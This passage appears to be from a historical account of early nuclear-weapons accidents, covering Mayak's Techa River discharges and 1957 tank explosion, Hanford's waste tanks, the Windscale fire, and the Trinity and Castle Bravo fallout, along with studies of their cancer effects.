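Mayak workers' average gamma-ray dose over their careers was higher than that of the atomic bomb survivors in the main study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*. Workers in the chemical and plutonium plants also inhaled much more plutonium than Americans or Britons in similar jobs. In *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues (2015) followed 25,757 workers up to 2008 and found that the risk of dying of cancer rose with the gamma-ray dose, even when they left out cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects.

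### The river and the lake

Mayak's separation plant produced its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949, and that year the site began discharging liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied water to villages downstream. Akleyev, a doctor at the Chelyabinsk centre that studies the villagers, describes the discharges as partly routine and partly emergency. They totalled about 2.75 million curies by 1956, and about 95 per cent of this entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. Later work on the plant's records suggests that the total is too low because it leaves out many short-lived substances.

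Most of the dumping therefore happened after the first bomb test, just as most of Hanford's iodine escaped after Japan had surrendered. The deadline for the first bomb may explain why Mayak opened without a way to store its waste, but not why the plant was still dumping waste in the river two years later.

No environmental measurements are available from the plant's first three years. In the summer of 1951 a survey found 5 roentgens an hour at spots on the riverbank in Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometres downstream. Anyone standing there would have reached the annual dose limit for Mayak workers in six hours. The villagers drank the river water, washed in it and gave it to their cattle and vegetables, and nobody had warned them. Their average dose was about 1.4 sieverts.

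The authorities banned the use of river water in Metlino that August. Other villages got wells only in 1953 and 1954, according to *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023). Officials moved about 7,500 people away from the river between 1953 and 1961, after they had received most of their dose.

In September 1951 the plant began sending its waste to Lake Karachay, a shallow lake on the site with no outlet. Using the lake from the start would probably have spared the villages much of their exposure, but storing waste there only postponed the problem. In the spring of 1967, after a dry winter, wind blew dust carrying about 600 curies of radioactivity from the exposed lake bed over 1,800 square kilometres. Contaminated groundwater spread about three kilometres from the lake. Workers did not finish covering the lake until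 2015.

| Where the waste went | Period | Radioactivity | People in the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techa River | 1949–56 | 2.75 million curies | About 28,000 in riverside villages |
| Lake Karachay | From 1951 | 120 million curies of long-lived material by 1990 | About 41,500 where the dust fell in 1967 |
| Cooled tanks | From 1953 | 20 million curies in the tank that exploded, of which 2 million left the site | About 270,000 where the fallout landed |

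### How the tank exploded

The tanks that Mayak opened in 1953 were an improvement. Cochran and colleagues describe 20 stainless-steel tanks, each holding 300 cubic metres in a buried concrete trench, though other accounts give 14 or 16 tanks. Cooling water flowed between each tank and the trench. The waste stayed in the tanks for about a year, according to DSA (2007), the Norwegian radiation authority. The plant then treated it again to recover more plutonium and uranium.

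Mayak's separation process used acetate. A litre of the waste held up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate, so a full tank could contain about 30 tons of the nitrate and 24 tons of the acetate. These salts are safe while dissolved in water, but when they are dry and hot, the nitrate supplies oxygen and the acetate burns, much as nitrate and charcoal do in gunpowder.

Radioactive decay heated the waste. The tank that exploded held about 20 million curies, or 740 million billion decays a second. At an average of roughly 0.7 million electronvolts per decay for the substances in the waste, that comes to about 80 kilowatts, enough to boil away a ton of water every eight hours. Without cooling, a full tank would have taken about three months to dry out, and a tank a quarter full about three weeks.

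Operators probably had weeks to notice that something was wrong. But some of the instruments that monitored the tanks had failed, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to repair them. As water evaporated, the tanks became lighter and rose, which broke the seals on the pipes that carried the waste. Waste leaked into the cooling water, and the plant did not have enough capacity to treat that water as well, so the operators switched to cooling the tanks only part of the time.

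The cooling system failed in one of the unmonitored tanks. It had been in poor condition, and nobody repaired the fault, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). The waste dried out and the salts heated to about 350 °C. At about 4.20 p.m. on Sunday 29 September 1957 they exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. The blast threw the tank's metre-thick concrete lid 25 metres and scattered 70 to 80 tons of waste.

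The switch to part-time cooling is the step that most resembles a choice between safety and output. Slowing the separation plant would have reduced the waste to treat, but none of these accounts mentions anyone proposing it. They also do not mention an order to keep up production, so pressure for output is a likely but undocumented explanation.

### Fallout and evacuation

About 90 per cent of the radioactivity fell within five kilometres of the tank. The other 2 million curies rose about a kilometre into the air and drifted north-east for 10 or 11 hours, leaving a strip of contaminated land some 300 kilometres long, known as the East Urals Radioactive Trace. Estimates of its area range from 15,000 to 23,000 square kilometres, but the authorities officially classified only the worst 1,000 square kilometres as contaminated.

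By the next morning Mayak's specialists had measured radiation along the trace as far as 105 kilometres away. Yet it took 7 to 14 days to move about 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages, where the average dose to the bone marrow was 570 millisieverts. Another 2,280 people left about eight months after the explosion, and the rest of the roughly 10,000 evacuees left after 11 to 22 months. The main obstacle was finding them somewhere to live. The last groups had already received almost all the dose they were going to get before they moved, so the move disrupted their lives without protecting them much.

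People who stayed behind ate contaminated food. Only one laboratory in the two most affected regions could test it, and there were no official limits for radioactivity in food until May 1958. In the first two years inspectors removed only 2 or 3 per cent of households' food and fodder.

### Did 200 people die?

Popular accounts often link the explosion to 200 victims but disagree about what happened to them. A Medley of Potpourri's *Kyshtym disaster* (2020), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article, lists an estimated 200 extra cancer cases, whereas others now give at least 200 deaths from radiation sickness. While the accident was still secret, Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, wrote that hundreds had died of radiation sickness, according to Deseret News' *USSR admits 57 N-blast at weapons plant*. A CIA file released in 1977 also quoted Soviet sources as saying that hundreds had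 been killed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

In 1989 the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated the Soviet specialists' own account, *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*. According to ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, the specialists attributed the explosion to a cooling failure and reported that about 10,000 people had left their homes and nobody had died. The Soviet news agency Tass compared the 2 million curies released with Chernobyl's 50 million, without counting the 18 million that had fallen close to the tank.

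The medical evidence supports what the government said about radiation sickness, although a government that had hidden the accident for 32 years was not a reliable source. Doctors examined people from the three nearest villages in the first days and weeks, and more than 2,000 others within ten months. They found some low blood counts, which later recovered, but no acute radiation sickness. The average marrow dose in the three nearest villages was about an eighth of the dose that kills half of those exposed. The 66 cases of chronic radiation sickness that popular accounts attribute to the explosion appear to come from the Techa villages.

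These examinations did not cover the people who cleaned up the site itself, where most of the waste fell, so the villagers' good results do not rule out deaths among the clean-up workers. *The 1957 accident* (Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues, 2019) used archive documents to assess the workers' doses.

The figure of 200 is more plausible as an estimate of cancers. Standring and colleagues give a combined dose of about 1,300 sieverts for the evacuees and 4,500 for the people who stayed. The usual rule of thumb, 5 extra cancer deaths per 100 sieverts, would give about 290 deaths. Nobody could confirm such a number by counting, because the 270,000 people in the area would have had tens of thousands of cancer deaths anyway.

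### Cancer in the two groups

Researchers have instead studied about 21,400 people from the more contaminated villages in the East Urals trace. Silkin and Krestinina (2022), in *East Ural Radioactive Trace*, counted 1,294 cancer deaths by 2014 and estimated that each 100 milligrays raised the risk by 5 per cent, with a likely range of 0.2 to 11 per cent. At the group's average dose of 36 milligrays, this comes to about 23 extra deaths, with a range of one to 50. When the researchers left out 2,055 people who had also lived by the Techa, the result was no longer statistically significant. Silkin, Krestinina and Akleyev (2020), in *Solid Cancer Incidence Risk among the Population Exposed*, found the same for new cases of cancer.

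The evidence from the Techa is stronger because the doses were higher, especially to bone marrow. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium in the body, so it settles in bone and irradiates the marrow for years. An early study that Standring and colleagues describe attributed about 3 per cent of 969 solid cancer deaths and 40 per cent of 50 leukaemia deaths to radiation, or 49 deaths in all. A later study, which covered more people and used better dose estimates, attributed 2.5 per cent of 1,842 solid cancer deaths and 63 per cent of 61 leukaemia deaths to radiation, or about 80 in all.

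These numbers are still uncertain. In the later study, each gray multiplied the risk of leukaemia by about five, with a likely range of three to 14. Davis, Krestinina and colleagues (2015) found in *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort* that cancer of the oesophagus accounted for part of the rise in solid cancers. Without it, the extra risk per 100 milligrays fell from 7.7 to 6.3 per cent, but the risk was still related to dose.

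The largest problem is uncertainty about the doses. Shishkina and colleagues calculated 1,500 possible dose histories for each of 48,036 people from both groups, based on where they had lived, what they probably ate and, for some, measurements of strontium in their bodies. An individual's marrow dose could easily be three times the best estimate or a third of it.

Researchers are now combining the two groups, which should make small effects easier to detect. But the United States, which had supported the research since 1994, ended its funding after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that many results are still unpublished.

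### Hanford's tanks

Hanford, unlike Mayak, put its most radioactive waste into tanks from the start, though the tanks were meant to be temporary. Between 1943 and 1964 workers built 149 single-shell tanks there, each with one layer of carbon steel inside concrete. The acidic waste would have eaten through the steel, so operators neutralised it with lye, which added to its volume and left a thick sludge that is hard to remove.

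The tanks began to leak in the 1950s. The Department of Energy lists 67 as known or suspected leakers, and about a million gallons have reached the soil. The worst leak was in 1973, when one tank lost 115,000 gallons over about seven weeks. Staff recorded the falling level, but nobody acted on the readings.

Hanford also created an explosion hazard much like Mayak's. In the 1950s it was running out of tank space, so operators added ferrocyanide, which made the radioactive caesium settle to the bottom. They could then pour the remaining liquid into the ground and refill the tanks. But ferrocyanide can burn or explode if it is dry, hot and mixed with nitrate, which the tanks held in large amounts. Around 1990 the risk caused serious concern, partly because of the Mayak explosion. Tests over the next few years showed that most of the ferrocyanide had broken down and that the waste was too wet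 to react.

Radiation also splits water and other chemicals in the waste, producing hydrogen. In one of the newer double-shell tanks, the sludge trapped the gas and released it in large bursts every few months, sometimes in concentrations that could burn. In 1993 engineers installed a pump that stirred the waste so that the gas escaped steadily.

Hanford still has about 56 million gallons of tank waste. In October 2025 it began turning some of the less radioactive part into glass. The Department of Energy estimated that year that finishing the cleanup of the whole site would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or some $35 billion in today's money. Most of the waste came from Cold War production, so wartime haste explains only part of the cleanup cost. But later tanks followed the wartime pattern, and Hanford was still building single-shell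 tanks almost 20 years after the war.

### Haste, coercion and ignorance

Haste best explains the hand recovery of fuel in 1949 and helps to explain why Mayak started up without waste storage. By 1957, eight years after the first bomb, both Stalin and Beria were dead. The tanks failed largely because earlier decisions had left the plant with instruments that nobody could reach and too little capacity to treat the cooling water.

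Coercion made it harder to object. Prisoners built the plant, and its workers signed secrecy oaths. But Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion*, a historian's account of the closed city beside the plant, also describes higher wages, better housing and good schools, which workers had reason to fear losing. Hanford also postponed dealing with its waste, without prison labour or a security chief in charge, which suggests that coercion was not the main reason for the postponement at Mayak. Coercion probably mattered more for the villagers, who could not find out about the hazard or complain about it.

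Ignorance only partly explains the harm at Mayak. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the workers' high doses to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, but Mayak had a dose limit and its records showed that workers were exceeding it. Managers may not have known how much radioactivity would collect in the Techa's mud, though they could have measured it before 1951. The plant's laboratory confirmed only after the accident that the dried salts could explode, but the designers had installed cooling because they knew the waste would overheat without it.

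By 1957 Slavsky, who had been chief engineer during the hand recovery, was the minister responsible for Mayak. His commission mainly blamed the head of the separation plant and its chief engineer for a gross violation of the rules on storing radioactive solutions. Mayak's director lost his job. The commission's finding was probably fair, but it did not blame the ministry, which was responsible for the plant's output targets and waste treatment capacity.

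## New demands on old reactors and the Windscale fire

Eleven days after the tank exploded at Mayak, workers at Windscale in north-west England discovered that one of their two plutonium reactors was on fire. The reactor was seven years old and was being used for a purpose its designers had not planned for.

Britain built the reactors, known as piles, because the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with its wartime allies in 1946. The military chiefs wanted 200 bombs by 1957. Engineers first considered cooling the piles with water, as at Hanford, but the only suitable site, in Scotland, needed a purification plant that might have delayed the project by two years. A pile that lost its water could also overheat very quickly, and Britain had little empty land to leave around one.

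They chose air cooling instead, which was faster and also looked safer. Fans blew air through channels in a block of graphite, past the fuel and up a chimney about 400 feet high. The two piles together were meant to make 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The cooling air, however, would feed any fire in the core and carry the smoke out of the chimney.

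Each fuel cartridge was a uranium rod about a foot long in an aluminium can, with fins that shed heat into the passing air. Because aluminium absorbs neutrons, the engineers decided in 1950 that the fins had to be smaller. Lowry (2017) quotes Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, as saying that staff clipped a million fins by hand in three weeks because the timetable left no time to send the cartridges back to the factory. The piles therefore started operating with less cooling surface than their designers had intended.

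### Energy stored in the graphite

Fast neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of their places. Moving one atom takes about 25 electronvolts, and a neutron produced by fission starts with about 2 million, so a single neutron can displace hundreds of atoms. Many of them stay out of place and hold extra energy, called Wigner energy after the physicist Eugene Wigner. When the graphite gets hot enough, the atoms slip back and release this energy as heat. That heat warms the graphite nearby, which can then release its own stored energy.

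American scientists had warned that a sudden release of energy from the graphite could start a fire, but the British had little experience of irradiated graphite. They took the problem seriously only after one of the piles heated up unexpectedly. From then on, staff periodically released the energy by a process called annealing. They cut the flow of air and ran the chain reaction at low power until the graphite reached about 250°C. Then they shut the reaction down and let the release spread through the core by itself.

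They did this eight times before October 1957. Each time, it became harder to release all the energy, and pockets of graphite stayed cold.

### Tritium before the test ban

In the mid-1950s Winston Churchill's government committed Britain to building a hydrogen bomb. The bomb's designers needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that a reactor can make by bombarding lithium with neutrons. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and the British expected it to begin in 1958. Building a new reactor would have taken too long, so Pile 1 had to make the tritium. One of the designs, a large fission bomb boosted with tritium, needed about five times as much tritium as the earlier plans.

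| Change in Pile 1 | Reason | Effect on the safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridges of lithium and magnesium | Neutrons turn the lithium into tritium | Both metals burn easily |
| Slightly enriched uranium | It replaces the neutrons that lithium absorbs | The core heats up in a different pattern |
| Smaller fins on the cans | Less aluminium absorbs fewer neutrons | The cartridges run hotter |
| More room inside the cans | Each cartridge holds more material | More material can burn if a can fails |

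Staff at Windscale warned their superiors about the flammable cartridges, and warned them again when the cans changed, but the superiors went ahead both times. After a first production run went well, the superiors assumed heat was not a serious problem and began full-scale production.

The thermocouples, which measure temperature, stayed where the designers had expected the hottest places to be when the pile was making plutonium. The tritium load created hot spots elsewhere, and annealing heated the core in a different pattern. The operators could therefore see safe temperatures while another part of the core was dangerously hot.

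### The fire, 7–11 October 1957

On the evening of Monday 7 October, the operators began the ninth annealing. By the next morning most of the thermocouples showed the graphite cooling, but the temperature in channel 20/53 was rising. The staff concluded that the energy release had died out in most of the core. Shortly after 11 a.m. they restarted the chain reaction to heat the graphite again. Temperatures then rose throughout the core, and the second heating appeared to have worked.

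The graphite should then have cooled slowly, but by early Thursday 10 October the temperature near channel 20/53 had reached about 400°C. The operators let in more air to cool it. Instruments in the chimney then detected radioactivity, which suggested that a cartridge had burst. Cartridges had burst before, so this did not seem like an emergency. But a cartridge was burning, and the extra air was helping the fire to spread.

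The remote scanner that could have found the burst cartridge had jammed. At about 4.30 p.m. two men in protective clothing pulled a plug from the front of the pile, looked in and saw red-hot fuel. It had probably been burning for about two days. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, estimate that the serious release of radioactivity began between 3 and 4 p.m. that day.

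That evening workers pushed undamaged cartridges out of the channels around the fire to make a firebreak. They tried to push the burning cartridges out with scaffolding poles but could not move them, and one pole came back dripping molten metal. They also ran the fans at full speed to try to blow out the flames, but this made the fire worse.

At 1.30 a.m. on Friday, about 11 tons of uranium were burning, and the heat threatened the concrete shield around the pile. Calder Hall, the new power station next door, was cooled by carbon dioxide and had just received 25 tons of it. Workers ran a pipe from there to the pile, but they could not get enough gas to the fire to have any effect.

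Water was the only option left. Hot metal can strip the oxygen from water and leave hydrogen, which could have exploded and broken open the shield. Tom Tuohy, the manager who took charge, told the inquiry about this fear. Workers fixed about a dozen fire hoses to scaffolding poles and pushed them into channels a metre above the hottest part of the fire. They turned on the water at about 9 a.m., while Tuohy stood on top of the pile listening for signs of a hydrogen reaction.

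There was no explosion, but the fire kept burning. Tuohy sent everyone except the fire chief out of the building and shut off the air. The flames soon died down. Air was the pile's only normal means of cooling, which may be why nobody had cut it off earlier. The water ran for another day until the core was cold. Later inspections found that the uranium and the other cartridges had burned and damaged the graphite close to them, but the graphite itself had not caught fire.

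### Cockcroft's filters

While the piles were under construction, the physicist Terence Price pointed out at a meeting that a cartridge might break open behind the core and catch fire, sending uranium dust up the chimney. The others thought the problem too difficult and left it out of the minutes. John Cockcroft, who directed the atomic research laboratory at Harwell, took it seriously and ordered filters for the chimneys.

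By then builders had already started the chimneys, so the filters had to go at the top, where workers winched them into place. Engineers resented the cost and delay and called them "Cockcroft's follies". During the fire the filters caught about 95 per cent of the radioactive dust. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, credits them with preventing a far worse accident.

The filters probably did much less to stop iodine. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a 2026 review, says the fire turned iodine into a vapour, and filters designed for dust let most vapours through. They mainly helped by holding back substances such as caesium and strontium, which would have contaminated farmland for decades. They also show that the British programme, despite its hurry, could accept an expensive precaution when someone senior enough insisted.

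### How much escaped

For many years the standard estimate was that the fire had released 740 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels) of iodine-131, or 20,000 curies. In 2007 Garland and Wakeford reanalysed the weather records and found that the cloud had extended further east than earlier researchers had thought. They raised the estimate to about 1,800 terabecquerels, or 49,000 curies, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two. The new estimate is around six times what Hanford released in the Green Run, but only about half of what Hanford's stacks released during ordinary operation in October 1945.

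The smoke also contained polonium-210, which the pile was making for the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. An early estimate of the release was 8.8 terabecquerels. Polonium is most dangerous when people inhale it, but official estimates of the harm did not include it until 1983.

British scientists knew that iodine would reach children through milk, and within days they found high levels in milk from local farms. They set a limit of 3,700 becquerels a litre, intended to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligrays. The authorities banned milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres and poured about three million litres down the drains. The ban lasted about six weeks in the worst-affected strip along the coast.

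McNally, Wakeford and colleagues report in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (2024) that the milk ban was only partly effective. Scientists measured the thyroids of 125 local people, 29 of them children. Most of the children had received a few tens of milligrays, but one had received 160, and others who drank local milk may have received up to 360. If everyone had obeyed the ban, it would have halved the total dose in Cumbria, the county around Windscale. By an earlier estimate, the remaining dose would cause about eight extra thyroid cancers there, so the ban would have prevented about another eight.

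### Cancers among neighbours and workers

Estimates for the whole population are higher because the cloud crossed most of England and reached the Continent, giving very small doses to millions of people. One calculation suggested about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe. In 1988 a government report estimated that the fire would probably cause about 100 deaths from all cancers over 40 to 50 years, and 90 non-fatal cancers. The higher release estimate of 2007 might add several dozen cases, according to Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007). As with the Mayak estimates, nobody could confirm these numbers by counting cases.

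McNally and colleagues studied thyroid cancer among people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958, the group in which an effect of the fire should have been clearest. They found five cases from 1981 to 2020 among the 4,709 people born in the two more contaminated areas, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of the county. The most contaminated area had no cases, but only 643 people had been born there.

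This rules out a large effect but not a small one. By the Chernobyl estimate, an average dose of 50 milligrays would have added less than one case to the seven. The researchers also had no reliable records from before 1981, so they would have missed any cancers in the first 23 years.

The men who fought the fire and cleaned up after it received more radiation than people living nearby. In *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues followed 470 of these men for 50 years. Their death rate from heart disease was a third higher than in England and Wales, but not significantly higher than in north-west England, where heart disease was more common. Overall, they died at about the same rate as other Sellafield workers who had not been involved.

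Men with higher recorded doses died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of men with lower doses, with a likely range of 1.05 to 4.5 times. This could easily be a coincidence, because the low end of that range is close to no difference and the study made many comparisons. But with only 470 men, the study could also have missed a real increase in some other cancer.

### The Penney inquiry

The Atomic Energy Authority asked William Penney, who led its weapons group, to investigate. Pile 1 had been making tritium for that group, so he was not a disinterested judge of whether the bomb programme had pushed the pile too hard. His committee began work on 17 October and reported nine days later. The full report was published as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

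The committee concluded that the main cause of the fire was the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too quickly. It thought this had probably burst a uranium cartridge but could not rule out that a lithium cartridge had failed first. It praised the staff's response to the fire.

The committee was much more critical of the organisation. The operators had no detailed manual for annealing, and the thermocouples were in the wrong places for it. Windscale was short of technical staff. It shared responsibility for the piles with the Authority's industrial headquarters and Harwell, an arrangement that left nobody clearly in charge of their safety. The committee asked for clearer responsibilities and better-defined limits on radiation doses.

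Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the report, and on 8 November the government published a White Paper that put part of the blame on the staff. Arnold thought this was unjust. In her book, she called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and blamed the plant's deficiencies. Barnaby (1998), in *No stranger to fall-out*, reports that a well-known man pressed Arnold to take out the passage defending the workers, and that she refused.

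Duco (2003), in the French account *Nuclear accidents*, puts more of the blame on the schedule. He argues that an accident was bound to happen because the whole British defence programme depended on the piles' output, and the piles were run with too few staff, too little equipment and too little understanding of the physics.

The deadline explains some of the deficiencies better than others. It is the main reason Pile 1 held flammable cartridges with reduced cooling and managers overruled the people who objected. It also helps explain why nobody moved the thermocouples. But Wigner energy would have built up without a deadline too, and the British had encountered the problem before they needed tritium. Nobody seems to have ordered the operators to rush the second heating, and with better instruments they might not have thought the heating necessary.

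Neither pile operated again after the fire. Pile 2 was undamaged, but the Authority judged it too dangerous to restart. Pile 1 still contains about 15 tons of uranium. Britain nevertheless carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test before the test ban, over the Pacific on 8 November 1957, the day the White Paper came out.

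## Full-scale tests with uncertain physics, from Trinity to Castle Bravo

Windscale's operators had annealed their pile eight times before the fire, but planners of the first test of a new kind of bomb have no earlier runs to learn from, and a smaller trial may not show the effect that matters. They can protect people by assuming the worst about everything they do not know or by moving everyone out of reach. American physicists took the first approach when they asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The planners of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, did not do enough of either, and radioactive fallout landed on people living more than 100 miles away.

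### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea almost at once, but it worried Arthur Compton.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy the air's electrons would radiate away. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, so they assumed that every direct hit caused a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction gave off the most energy possible and that all of it stayed nearby as heat.

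Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could have heated enough air to that temperature, and the electrons in so large a fireball would also have lost heat in another way. The three physicists still wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Calculations in 1979 ruled out igniting either the air or the oceans.

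Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. That threshold was not very strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. The source of the figure is unclear, since the 1946 calculation gives a ratio of losses to gains and not a probability. Bethe maintained that there had never been any chance. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on the end of the world before the first test.

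### Trinity

That test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. It was timed for the Potsdam conference near Berlin, where President Truman would meet Stalin and Churchill from 17 July. Truman had put the conference off until July so that he would know whether the bomb worked. When thunderstorms reached the test site during the night, Groves accepted a delay of only about an hour and a half, although rain could have brought radioactive dust down on nearby towns.

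The Army had soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate people, but it did not warn anyone before the Trinity test or move anyone after it. Radioactive dust fell on ranches to the north-east and burned the backs of cattle. Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the fallout had been a potentially very serious hazard over a strip about 90 miles long and 30 wide. He recommended that any similar test take place at least 150 miles from where anyone lived.

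In 2020 National Cancer Institute researchers estimated that fallout from Trinity had caused hundreds of cancers, mostly of the thyroid, though the estimate is very uncertain because few measurements exist from the time. Congress began compensating people downwind of the Nevada test site in 1990 but did not include those living near the Trinity site until 2025.

Groves was reluctant to wait for better weather because of the Potsdam conference, but the conference does not explain the lack of warning, since giving one would have taken little time. A warning would, however, have revealed the test.

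### Fifteen megatons instead of six

In November 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device, Mike, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons (million tons of TNT) but weighed 80,000 pounds and needed refrigeration. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a less powerful thermonuclear device that a bomber could carry. The United States responded with an emergency programme to produce a deliverable hydrogen bomb as early as possible, according to *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the Defense Department (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). Bravo, the first shot of the Castle series, was the programme's most important test.

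Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid that needs no refrigeration. It combines lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. A neutron splits lithium-6 into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses easily with the deuterium.

The rest was mostly lithium-7. The designers expected it to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes about a second to decay. The explosion is over in roughly a millionth of a second, so lithium-7 should have contributed almost nothing. But the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons fast enough to break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 supplied extra tritium without using up neutrons. This tritium fueled more fusion, which released more fast neutrons and split more of the uranium around the fuel.

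Castle Bravo's designers had predicted a yield of five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but the bomb produced 15. The excess is usually attributed to lithium-7, though the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* notes that details of the miscalculation are still classified.

Bravo's yield of 15 megatons was within the range planners had been told to allow for. Kunkle and Ristvet found a message of 18 February 1954 in which the Los Alamos designers gave an upper limit of about that size. The designers did not expect so high a yield but thought safety plans should cover it. The rule for Castle was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most likely one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had told his staff in December to plan for even more than 15 megatons. Planning for a high yield may have saved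 the lives of people close to the test, but it did not protect the islanders, because the planners had also misjudged the cloud.

### The decision to fire

Particles from a mushroom cloud drift with the wind at each height as they fall, so the planners needed forecasts for many layers of air. Several days before the test, they expected the fallout to spread in a fan from north-west to north-east of Bikini Atoll, the test site. Rongelap, the nearest inhabited atoll to the east, lay outside the fan. The task force searched for ships to the north-west, according to *Bravo Test*, a chapter on the shot.

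By the midnight briefing the outlook for Bikini itself was unfavourable. The winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet were light and variable, and the forecasters pessimistically assumed they would blow towards Rongelap at 10 knots. At that speed debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach the atoll, and *The Bravo Accident* explains that the planners expected it to have decayed to safe levels by then. They moved their smaller ships from 30 miles away to 50.

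The task force commander, General Percy Clarkson, confirmed the order to fire. His scientific director was Alvin Graves, who had survived the accident that killed Slotin. The bomb exploded at 6.45 a.m.

The official Danger Area around the test site measured about 335 miles by 150, and its main purpose was to keep foreign observers away. Planners had first drawn its eastern edge between Rongelap and Ailinginae, a neighbouring atoll where Rongelap's people fished and gathered food. Enforcing that boundary might have meant moving them, so the Navy shifted it west of Ailinginae. To guard against fallout, the planners relied on a separate wedge-shaped zone, 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long. They aimed it according to the winds, and it could not include inhabited islands.

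### Did the winds shift?

Kunkle and Ristvet reject the explanation that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the press on 31 March. Strauss said the wind had failed to follow the forecast and had shifted south, which would make the exposure mainly bad luck. For the upper winds that mattered, the forecast was off by about 10 degrees, which was within normal error. The lower winds changed more, but debris at those heights soon fell into the trade winds, which carried it back towards Bikini. The task force's own weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad.

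The planners had misjudged the size of the cloud. After Mike, monitors could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. One explanation was that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would decay for months before coming down. The planners did not fully trust this explanation, but they reasoned that debris falling 5,000 feet an hour from the base of the stratosphere, at 60,000 feet, would take 12 hours to land and would by then be weak and widely scattered. They therefore treated the fallout as coming from a column only 15 miles across.

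Bravo's fireball picked up about ten million tons of coral from the reef. The cloud spread to roughly 100 miles across in the stratosphere, and its larger particles fell much faster than 5,000 feet an hour. Based on winds measured shortly before the explosion, the centre line of the fallout would pass 45 miles from Rongelap. At that distance, fallout from a column with a radius of 7.5 miles would have missed the atoll, but fallout from a cloud with a radius of 50 miles would reach it.

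Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. They cite Union, a seven-megaton shot later in the series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Bravo's. If Union's cloud had stayed in the same proportion to Bravo's, its radius would have reached about 30 miles, which is 15 miles short of Rongelap on Bravo's winds. Some fallout would probably still have arrived, but Bravo's larger yield may have made much more difference than they suggest.

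Their finding about the wind is more convincing, but it does not excuse the task force. Over the 125 miles to Rongelap, an error of 10 degrees moves the fallout by about 22 miles. A plan that needed a more accurate forecast than that had too little safety margin. Bravo was more than 600 times as powerful as Trinity, and Warren had wanted nobody living within 150 miles of another test like Trinity.

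### Evacuating the atolls

The first warning came from Rongerik, an atoll east of Rongelap with an American weather station. By 2.50 that afternoon, radiation there had exceeded the station monitor's maximum reading of 100 milliroentgens an hour. The warning reached the command ship at about four o'clock, but the staff doubted it because a tracking aircraft had reported clean air near Rongerik. The aircraft had never flown there. That evening a second aircraft found contamination, and the command ordered more flights, but the orders sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

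Just after midnight, the task force told the men on Rongerik to stay inside metal buildings. Nobody told the people of Rongelap anything until the following evening. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, had already closed the wells on his own initiative.

| Atoll | People | Miles from the test | Hours until the last left | Estimated external dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 155 | 34 | 78 |
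| Rongelap | 64 | 125 | 53 | 130 |
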